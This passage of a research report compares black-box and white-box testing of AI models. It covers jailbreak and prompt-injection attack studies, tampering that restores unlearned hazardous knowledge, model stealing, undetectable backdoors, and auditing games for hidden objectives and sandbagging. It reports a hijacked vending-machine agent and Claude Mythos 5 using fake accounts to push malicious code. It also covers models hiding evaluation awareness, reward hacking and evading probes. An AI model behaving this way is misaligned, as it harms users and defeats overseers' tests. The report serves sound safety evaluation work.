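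When a query attack lowers a model's accuracy further than gradient attacks do, it proves that the gradient attacks missed faults, but it does not measure how many remain. The defended model described earlier kept 79.67% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 47.99% against Square Attack, a query attack, so the first figure was too high by more than 30 points. A version of Auto-PGD that used the ratio loss and aimed at particular wrong answers then reduced accuracy to 41.16%, which is a better estimate than Square Attack gave.

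How often a black-box attack beats gradient attacks depends on the dataset. Among Croce and Hein's 28 CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on seven, but beat the best gradient attack on only one. On eight of the nine MNIST models, it beat every gradient attack, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. Those leads are too small to show that the gradients were useless, because a gradient search may also do slightly worse when it stops at a local maximum of the loss.

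Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. Developers also overestimated the robustness of models with random components. One such classifier had a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%, which fell to 26.3% when Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD.

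### Gradients, search and people against language models

Gradient attacks work less reliably on language models, because a tester has to replace whole tokens instead of taking small steps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other methods against 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which third-party text, such as an email, takes control of a model working for someone else.

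Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and people. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model learns from the scores its attempts receive. In their search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, and the new rates were above 90% for most of them.

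Nasr and colleagues used gradients on only one of the 12 defences. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time there, and reinforcement learning 98%. One result is not enough to rank the two methods, but they call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. They also note that a standard gradient attack takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a string of only 20 tokens.

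People did best, in an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 69% for the search attack. They had less information than automated attacks usually use, and did not know which defences they faced or whether there were any. However, the comparison favours them because a scenario counted as a success if any one participant succeeded. Single attempts seldom worked, and against one of the defences, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of six models.

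Automated attacks have improved since then. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that design new gradient attacks by combining and adjusting more than 30 earlier methods. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new attack succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. On a model that screens messages for harmful content, the success rate rose from 48% to 80%. Earlier gradient attacks were therefore weak partly because of their algorithms, and a model's resistance to an older attack is now weaker evidence that it is secure.

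Query attacks have also become stronger. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a group of defending models while they learned to resist it. It can send a limited number of queries and often has access to token probabilities, but not to gradients. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it found more working attacks than the human participants had. GPT-5.5, without special training, roughly matched people when it could not query the target and did much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

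These results do not show whether gradients or queries now work better, because neither study ran the other's attack on its own target. Nasr and colleagues' search attack also got past Meta-SecAlign, with a 96% success rate, but their test involved an agent using tools, while the new gradient attacks only had to make the model output one word.

*SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, uses one protocol to test 16 attacks that need only queries and four that need access to the model's internals. It treats the attacks that need internal access as distinct threats, not simply stronger versions of the others. This fits the evidence better than a single ranking, since someone who can only query the model and someone who has its parameters can find different faults.

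### Using tampering to predict attacks through prompts

White-box access may still help a tester estimate the damage that unknown prompts could do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this with attacks that change a model's parameters or activations. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, each trained with one of eight methods to forget hazardous biology. They ran five attacks through the input and six tampering attacks on each version, then measured how much of the knowledge came back on a multiple-choice test. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

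| Model | Score with no attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Quality of long answers, 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack. Che and colleagues then used an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only team members linked to the institute could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. A developer could therefore use the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might bring out, though the estimate was too low for five models, or about 8%.

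The estimate can also be far too high. For the model with representation rerouting, a tester using prompts would conclude that the knowledge was almost gone, while one using fine-tuning would find most of it. If users can reach the model only through prompts, the prompt test may be closer to what they can achieve. The fine-tuning test still shows that the model holds the knowledge, which matters if someone later finds a better prompt.

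Fine-tuning probably restored knowledge that the models had only suppressed, rather than teaching them the subject again. A single update on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one update on other material is very unlikely to teach that much. Fine-tuning also took little compute. Che and colleagues used between one and 16 forward-and-backward passes for most of these attacks, while the best-known gradient search for prompts needed 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes.

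Other kinds of tampering were weaker, but their results correlated more closely with those of input attacks. Models that were vulnerable when testers altered their activations, removed some of their parameters or fine-tuned them on unrelated text also tended to be vulnerable to prompts. Che and colleagues used the results of other attacks to predict each model's worst result from an input attack. With four predictors, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when they used only input attacks and 0.83 when they added tampering, so the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%. The gain is useful but modest, because the input attacks already predicted one another well.

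Che and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than input attacks, but with so few models they found no clear evidence that the results of tampering and input attacks were correlated. All the models in both experiments came from the same base model. Tampering results on the first biology test also poorly predicted results on a second one from the UK institute. The evidence supports tampering as an extra test of how thoroughly a developer has removed an ability, but a tester still has to run attacks through prompts.

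### Do parameters help to identify training data?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. A model usually has a lower loss on records it was trained on, and a tester can calculate the loss from the probability the model assigns to the right answer. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved that the best possible attack depends only on the loss, under a few assumptions about how the parameters are distributed. Black-box attacks can then be as good as white-box ones.

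A simple assumption of this kind shows how the parameters can drop out of the problem. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to different parameters. Suppose that training ends at the parameters θ with a probability proportional to e^(−total loss/T), where T sets how much chance is involved. For a record z with loss ℓ(θ, z), Bayes' rule then says that seeing the model multiplies the odds that z was in the training data by

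e^(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) / (average of e^(−ℓ(θ′, z)/T) over models θ′ trained without z)

The top line uses the loss of the model under test. The bottom line corrects for how easy the record is, since any decent model will do well on an easy one. With T = 1 and cross-entropy loss, e^(−ℓ) is the probability the model gives the right answer. If that probability is 0.9, and models trained without the record average 0.6, the odds that the record was in the training data rise by a factor of 1.5. A tester who began at 50% would end at 60% without looking at the model's parameters.

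Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, replied that this result does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. This method updates the parameters after each small random batch of records, so the randomness in the trained model depends on the data, whereas the formula above treats it as a fixed amount T. Suri and colleagues showed that the best attack on models trained this way needs the parameters.

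They also built one, the Inverse Hessian Attack. The Hessian is a table of how each slope of the loss changes as each parameter changes. A tester can multiply its inverse by a record's gradient to estimate how far the parameters would move if that record counted for more or less in training. Neither the record's loss nor any other output the model gives for it contains this information.

The dispute has not fully changed practice. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) repeats the argument that black-box attacks are nearly as effective, and sets white-box attacks aside because real attackers can usually only query the model. Suri and colleagues have the better theoretical case for models trained in the usual way, but both results concern the best possible attack. Sablayrolles and colleagues could only approximate theirs, because it could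 not be computed exactly in practice. An auditor with the parameters therefore has good reason to run both kinds of attack, as with PGD and Square Attack.

### The case for assuming the worst

A test that assumes full knowledge stays valid when attackers learn more. Nasr and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle and also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They don't consider a defence fundamentally secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

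In one of their experiments, keeping the workings of a defence secret stopped some attacks, but most still succeeded. The defence, MELON, runs a model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, MELON concludes that a planted instruction caused them. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the second run, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

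Outsiders can also recover parts of a model by querying it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This layer is a matrix that turns a list of hidden numbers into one logit for each token. There are far fewer hidden numbers than tokens, so the logits cannot all vary independently. Suppose a model has two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₂, and three tokens with logits h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The third logit is the sum of the other two for every prompt. An outsider who can collect several sets of logits will notice this and can conclude that the model has two hidden numbers.

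The same reasoning works for thousands of tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used it to show that ada has 1,024 hidden numbers and babbage 2,048, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The outsider recovers the matrix only up to certain symmetries, because different choices of hidden numbers can produce the same logits. They also found how many hidden numbers gpt-3.5-turbo has, and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost under $2,000 in queries. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that other researchers have recovered prompts and the method a model uses to choose its next token.

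All of these are isolated parts. An attacker who has only the last layer cannot run a backward pass to the input, because that requires every layer in between. Query-based extraction is therefore a weaker reason to assume an attacker has full knowledge than the risk that someone steals or publishes the whole model file. Extraction does show that a developer cannot rely on an interface to keep everything behind it secret.

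Che and colleagues add an argument from engineering, where builders design a structure to carry several times the expected load in case their estimate is wrong. Testers of language models face similar uncertainty because they cannot search all possible prompts. A test harsher than normal use gives them a margin for what they have missed.

### The case for a realistic attacker

The opposing argument is that a developer with limited time may spend it on failures that will never happen. The table from Che and colleagues shows how this can also make a model worse. TAR was designed to resist fine-tuning, and it was the only method in the study that largely did so. But the model trained with it scored 0.12 for long answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and its writing was often not fluent. If customers could never fine-tune the model, the developer would have made it much worse to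 stop an attack that nobody could carry out.

An unrealistic test can also produce successes that are weak evidence about security. Wallace and colleagues warn that an automated attacker may "cheat" by changing things that no real attacker controls, such as how a search tool works. They let GPT-Red alter only one tool response or a small set of unprotected files. For example, it could rewrite one web page that the target reads, but not the user's own instructions. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these rules. GPT-Red usually saw the user's latest message and the original text it was replacing.

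Even this attacker often saw token probabilities and the target's full record of its work, which an outsider might not see. In one set of tests, its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, and Wallace and colleagues say this overstates the danger from real attackers because the tests left out the protections used with the deployed model. A realistic test needs as much justification as a worst-case one, because each restriction on the attacker rests on an assumption about real attackers that may be false.

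Partial knowledge can be enough for a real attack. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and a simulation to practice on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A test limited to what an outsider could learn on the first day would not have covered an attacker who had time to build such a simulation.

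### Open weights, hosted models and devices

For an open-weight model, the realistic assumption is that attackers have full knowledge, so a developer needs to run white-box attacks and tampering tests before release. Che and colleagues point out that developers have not always done this, and that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. Testing with prompts alone would not reveal the extra danger of open weights, which comes from what people can do with the weights besides prompting the model. *SoK* found that the same query attacks drew new harmful answers from hosted models 20.4% of the time and from open ones 21.2% of the time.

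Most attackers can only query a hosted model, but they may know a great deal about its defences. The main test should therefore use strong query attacks and human testers on the whole system, and the testers should know how the defences work. White-box attacks are also worth running if the assessor has access, because they may lead to prompts that work through the interface. If the model fails only when someone changes its weights, the developer may do better to guard them more closely than to retrain the model. Guarding the weights is not enough if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, because customers can then do some of the same tampering without seeing the weights.

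A model on a phone or other device is closer to an open-weight model than to a hosted one, because the user has the file, and encryption or special hardware may only delay someone who wants to copy it. Developers often compress such models by rounding their numbers to a few possible values. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavy rounding masks gradients and makes the model appear resistant to attack. An attacker can get around this by developing an attack on the uncompressed version, which has smooth gradients, and then using it on the device. According to the same source, such transferred attacks often have a higher success rate on compressed models than on uncompressed ones. A tester should therefore also develop attacks on the uncompressed model and check each one on the exact version that ships.

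## Do assessors who see inside a model find hidden faults that others miss?

Some faults appear only when the input contains a rare trigger. If the trigger is a five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases, and a tester sending a thousand queries a second would need about three billion years to try them all. Researchers call such a fault a backdoor if someone planted it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding assistant that adds security holes only when the input contains both American coding conventions and the name of a particular company, a combination the developer's tests would be unlikely to include. They cite research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

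Other faults do not show when the model detects that it is being tested. In both cases the queries reveal no fault, and sending more of the same kind helps little. An assessor with white-box access might find a trace of the fault in the parameters or activations without triggering it.

### A limit on what inspection can find

Even full access does not guarantee that an assessor can find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, for example by altering the last digits of the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on a sample of applications and finds it accurate.

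Goldwasser and colleagues' result for black-box access rests on digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged one. If secure signatures exist, as cryptographers generally believe, a tester making any feasible number of queries will not find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The construction works for any model, but its guarantee does not cover a tester who reads the network and might notice the part that checks signatures.

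The white-box result is narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and training fits only the final set. The dishonest company uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing, unless it can also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. For one type of network, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, which uses ReLU, the problem is to find a hidden group of points that are all linked to one another in an otherwise random web of links.

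Undetectable backdoors also limit verification. Suppose honest training produces a classifier that withstands every small change to its input. A backdoored version could have a harmful small change for every input and still be indistinguishable from the honest one. A sound verifier could never prove the backdoored version robust, so quickly proving the honest one robust would tell the two apart. Every fast and sound verifier must therefore nearly always return "unknown" for such networks, even when they are honest. A complete verifier could settle the question, but it would take an impractically long time.

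These proofs show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that most backdoors are undetectable. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended white-box undetectability to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. They describe an existing extension to language models as far from practical.

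An attacker who can only add examples to the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model must then learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded on an easy rule, and neither did better than chance on a hard one. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which white-box access does not provide. These usually come from red-teaming or an investigation after an attack. Kaneko therefore distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof does not cover detection.

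Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To add 20 and 30 safely, a user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the program for 20 + 17 and 30 − 17, then for the sum of the two results, 37 + 13. The user never asks for 20 + 30, so a wrong answer planted there does no harm. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

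This defence needs only queries, but the true answers must follow a regular pattern, such as a nearly linear formula. Loan decisions might come close to this, but good answers to open-ended questions do not, so for language models the evidence on hidden faults comes from experiments.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game. Researchers trained a model with a hidden fault, and teams who did not know what it was tried to find it. The fault was a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores the model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

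The team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data. Training data can reveal an objective, because a team can search it for text that describes or rewards the behaviour. The game therefore cannot show which kind of access the losing team needed. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one.

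### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A model that sandbags on a test of hacking skill may seem safe enough to release with weak safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could catch this. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tasks.

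In a practice game with simple models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading its answers and raised no false alarms. The main game was much harder. The red team gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, and made the sandbaggers' mistakes resemble those of a real weaker model. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to use prompts, transcripts and probes, then another 80 hours in which it could also retrain the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

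| Model | Truth | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The rules probably exaggerated these figures, because the team could win only by rating every sandbagger at least 90% likely to be sandbagging and every honest model at most 50% likely.

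A probe is a small scorer like the earlier one with three inputs, but its inputs are a model's activations. To train a probe to detect deception, the blue team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its activations and fitted weights that separated the two cases. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tasks, although the team had found nothing suspicious using prompts and transcripts. But Baobab's double negatives also raised its probe's score, and the team had no clean way to correct for that. When the team asked Oak to underperform, the final-layer probe's score did not rise as it should have. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on them, although Taylor and colleagues judge that doing so would have made its predictions somewhat better.

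Retraining worked best. The blue team fine-tuned a model on a single correct example from a task and then retested it on that task. Cedar improved sharply on several tasks. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that one example raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. Honest models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Such gains don't matter to a developer who only wants an accurate measure of a model's abilities, because retraining brings out the full ability whether or not the model was hiding it, but they can mislead an auditor who has to say whether the model was sandbagging.

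This was not a clean comparison of access levels, because the first phase mixed queries with probes and the same team had more time with the same models in the second. The rules also favoured methods that look inside the model, because the red team could train its models to defeat query-based checks but not probes. Taylor and colleagues do not offer general detection rates, since the two games involved one blue team and ten models. Retraining, the most successful method, needs only a fine-tuning interface.

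### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat each test many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

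With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all used queries:

- **Text completion (58.0%)** gives the model plain text to continue, without marking it as part of a conversation.
- **User sampling (53.2%)** has the model write what the user might say next.
- **Prefilling (51.6%)** supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets the model finish it.

In each case, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat. Good prompting therefore contributed more than the technique alone.

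The investigator's inside tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. People or another model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering vectors push the activations towards a concept such as honesty.

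On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most strongly not to admit their faults, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed false leads.

Some methods found hidden behaviours that others missed, which the averages don't show. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in one run of 16 using chat alone, in eight using a sparse autoencoder and in 14 using activation oracles. The autoencoder showed active features about AI governance, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. But prefilling and text completion with a prompt-writing helper did slightly better, with 15 runs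 each. Another model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. None of the tools that look inside the model helped find this behaviour, while user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs because the imagined users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

The best "black-box" tools in AuditBench require more than an ordinary chat window. A tester must be able to start the model's answer, write its next user message or remove the conversation's formatting, and a developer can block all three in a hosted product. An outsider limited to chat would be closer to the 35.5%.

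Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can reveal good evidence without helping the investigator. On a model that faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, the autoencoder showed features about the format of competition problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. Earlier, in October 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues compared black-box and white-box methods on language models that kept knowledge secret. Their evaluation was static, with no investigator that had to choose and use the tools, so even a high score would not show that an auditor could turn the same evidence into a correct finding.

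AuditBench is limited because its main results all come from one base model and one fairly small investigator. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour may also leave clearer traces in its activations than a fault that develops gradually, which would make white-box tools look more effective than they are on real models.

### Measuring a dependence by steering

Steering can also test whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a person's race. In Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, the auditor first finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to the concept, using texts that express it to different degrees. For each test prompt, the auditor removes explicit mentions of the concept and changes the activations h at one layer to

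h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v is the steering vector, v̂ is the same direction with length one, and ρ is how far the activations already lie along that direction from a neutral point. Subtracting ρv̂ removes whatever the prompt implied about race, and adding λv puts a chosen amount back. The auditor runs the model with λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and fits a straight line to the results. If the chance of a conviction rises from 60% at λ = −1 to 70% at λ = 1, the slope is 5 percentage points per unit of λ. A slope near zero means the answer hardly depends on the concept.

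In one set of tests, the models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a single written remark. The query tests either changed the dialect of the remark or stated the speaker's race. The steering tests used vectors from two collections of text. The figures are in percentage points, and positive figures mean more convictions for Black speakers.

| Model | Queries, dialect changed | Queries, race stated | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
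|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Steering gave the same direction of bias for every model, while the two query tests disagreed widely. An auditor who changed only the dialect would have concluded that most of these models had little racial bias. The steering scores are less reliable for the size of the bias; Saul-7B's dropped from 19.66 to 4.62. They are also slopes, not differences between two groups, so they are not on the same scale as the query scores.

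Steering measures how a model responds when its activations are altered, which is not necessarily how it treats real defendants. When a prompt stated that the speaker was Black, all four models convicted less often, the opposite of what steering suggested. One explanation is that developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race openly, and that this training does not carry over to subtler cues. Cyberey and colleagues tested a related idea for gender. When they added strong indirect cues to the prompts, the bias measured by queries increased towards the steering estimates. On university admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly found little bias, so steering does not always indicate bias. Because the check with indirect cues used only queries, a well-designed query test could have found the bias too, but the steering result gave auditors a reason to look for it.

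### Models that suspect a test

A query test relies on the model behaving in the test as it would in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

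A model that only mentions that a query might be a test may still behave normally. In the worst case, though, a model behaves well whenever it identifies a query as a possible test, so only the remaining 4% of queries are informative. For 3,000 clean random queries, the earlier bound of 3/n limited the failure rate to 0.1%. With only 120 informative queries, the bound rises to 3/120, or 2.5%, for inputs that the model treats as real use. If the model identified every query as a possible test, the clean result would set no bound on the failure rate for those inputs.

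Assessors cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that could separate test prompts from real ones. An assessor with access to activations can therefore look for signs that a model distinguishes tests from real use, even when its output doesn't mention it.

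Anthropic uses white-box methods to look for hidden faults. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of its audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appears in the model's internals and is linked to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour became better or worse. A tester with white-box access could investigate this by steering the model away from the idea of a test and comparing its choices with and without steering, though steering may also change other things.

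The question matters for interpreting recent incidents. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its developer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test.

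Signs that a model thinks it is being tested cast more doubt on its good behaviour than on its bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Its reasons were invalid, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

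### False alarms and good questions

Most of the case against white-box methods can be drawn from the experiments above. These methods raised false alarms on honest models and missed Oak, and in AuditBench they did worse than well-written prompts. It is also easy to misread a feature's label as evidence of a hidden fault. After the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its most active feature during the tests had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model had not refused anything. A blue team that saw this could have wrongly concluded that the model was sandbagging.

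False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and a probe catches 90% of the faulty models but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 9 faulty models and 99 sound ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. An auditor using this probe needs a second, independent check before reporting a fault.

Query methods can also mislead investigators. The honest model Yew was a copy of the small reference model that the blue team already trusted, padded with layers that did nothing. The team still thought Yew was 95% likely to be sandbagging, partly because Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An AI agent that read transcripts for the team judged Baobab's score of 49.9% suspiciously close to 50%. In AuditBench, giving the investigator summaries of earlier test conversations lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, because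 it followed the ideas in the summaries instead of exploring for itself.

Sceptics have a stronger case when they argue that looking inside a model adds little to good questioning. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent with no tools for looking inside the model held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted faults. For a developer with a limited budget, the AuditBench results support paying for better prompts before interpretability research.

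But AuditBench gave the investigator either a tool for querying the model or a tool for looking inside it, never both, so it did not measure how much the inside tools add to strong questioning. Its models also had no particular reason to behave differently in a test. Prompts do worse against a model that hides its fault from questioners, as Cedar did. In Cedar's case, the probes and retraining both gave the right signal. Jordan Taylor, first author of the sandbagging study, wrote in a personal post in 2026 that auditors today can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it, either with white-box techniques or by prefilling. Taylor warned that the task may be easy at present and that such faults could be harder to find in more capable models.

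White-box methods are most defensible when used to suggest where to look. In the AI regulation case, the autoencoder gave the investigator a topic but did not prove that the model was biased. The evidence came from the model's answers, which anyone with query access could check. This approach does not work for a backdoor with a secret trigger, because an auditor who finds a suspicious pattern may have no prompt that activates the backdoor.

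White-box methods also lose their value if developers train against them. Taylor and colleagues barred the red team from doing this, citing research showing that training can teach a model to evade white-box detectors. If a developer rewards a model for a low score on a deception probe, the model may learn to keep its score low while still deceiving. Before relying on a probe, an assessor therefore has to know whether the developer used it, or a similar one, in training.

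## How do standards and laws tie tests to access?

Developers mostly decide how much of a model an outside assessor may see, unless a standard, contract or law requires them to show more. Rule-makers have linked tests to access in four ways. A catalogue lists attacks by the knowledge each one needs. A risk chain starts with the threats to a particular system and derives the tests from them. A ladder ranks attacks, access or confidence in numbered levels. Under an escalation rule, the assessor gets documents first, and gets access to the model's parameters only if everything else has failed to settle the question.

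### A catalogue of attacks

ETSI's technical report on security testing, TR 104 066 of July 2024, is mainly a catalogue. Clause 4.4.2 describes attacks that need "full knowledge" of the model, and clause 4.4.3 describes those that need "zero knowledge". ETSI rates 12 techniques of the first kind and eight of the second. The ratings cover computing cost, the number of queries, and the quality of the examples, which means how close the changed inputs stay to the originals. Four rows show the range:

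| Attack | Knowledge | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality of examples | Aims at a chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | full | high | high | low | yes |
| Carlini–Wagner | full | low | low | very high | yes |
| ZOO | zero | low | medium | high | yes |
| Square Attack | zero | medium | low | medium | no |

An assessor who can only send queries crosses out the 12 rows that require full knowledge of the model, while one who has the parameters keeps all 20. The ratings then help the assessor choose among the remaining rows. An assessor might choose the fast gradient sign method to check many images quickly, or the Carlini–Wagner attack to get a close estimate of the distance to the nearest failure. ISO/IEC 24029 sorts methods by the kind of evidence they produce, so it doesn't directly show which ones an assessor can run.

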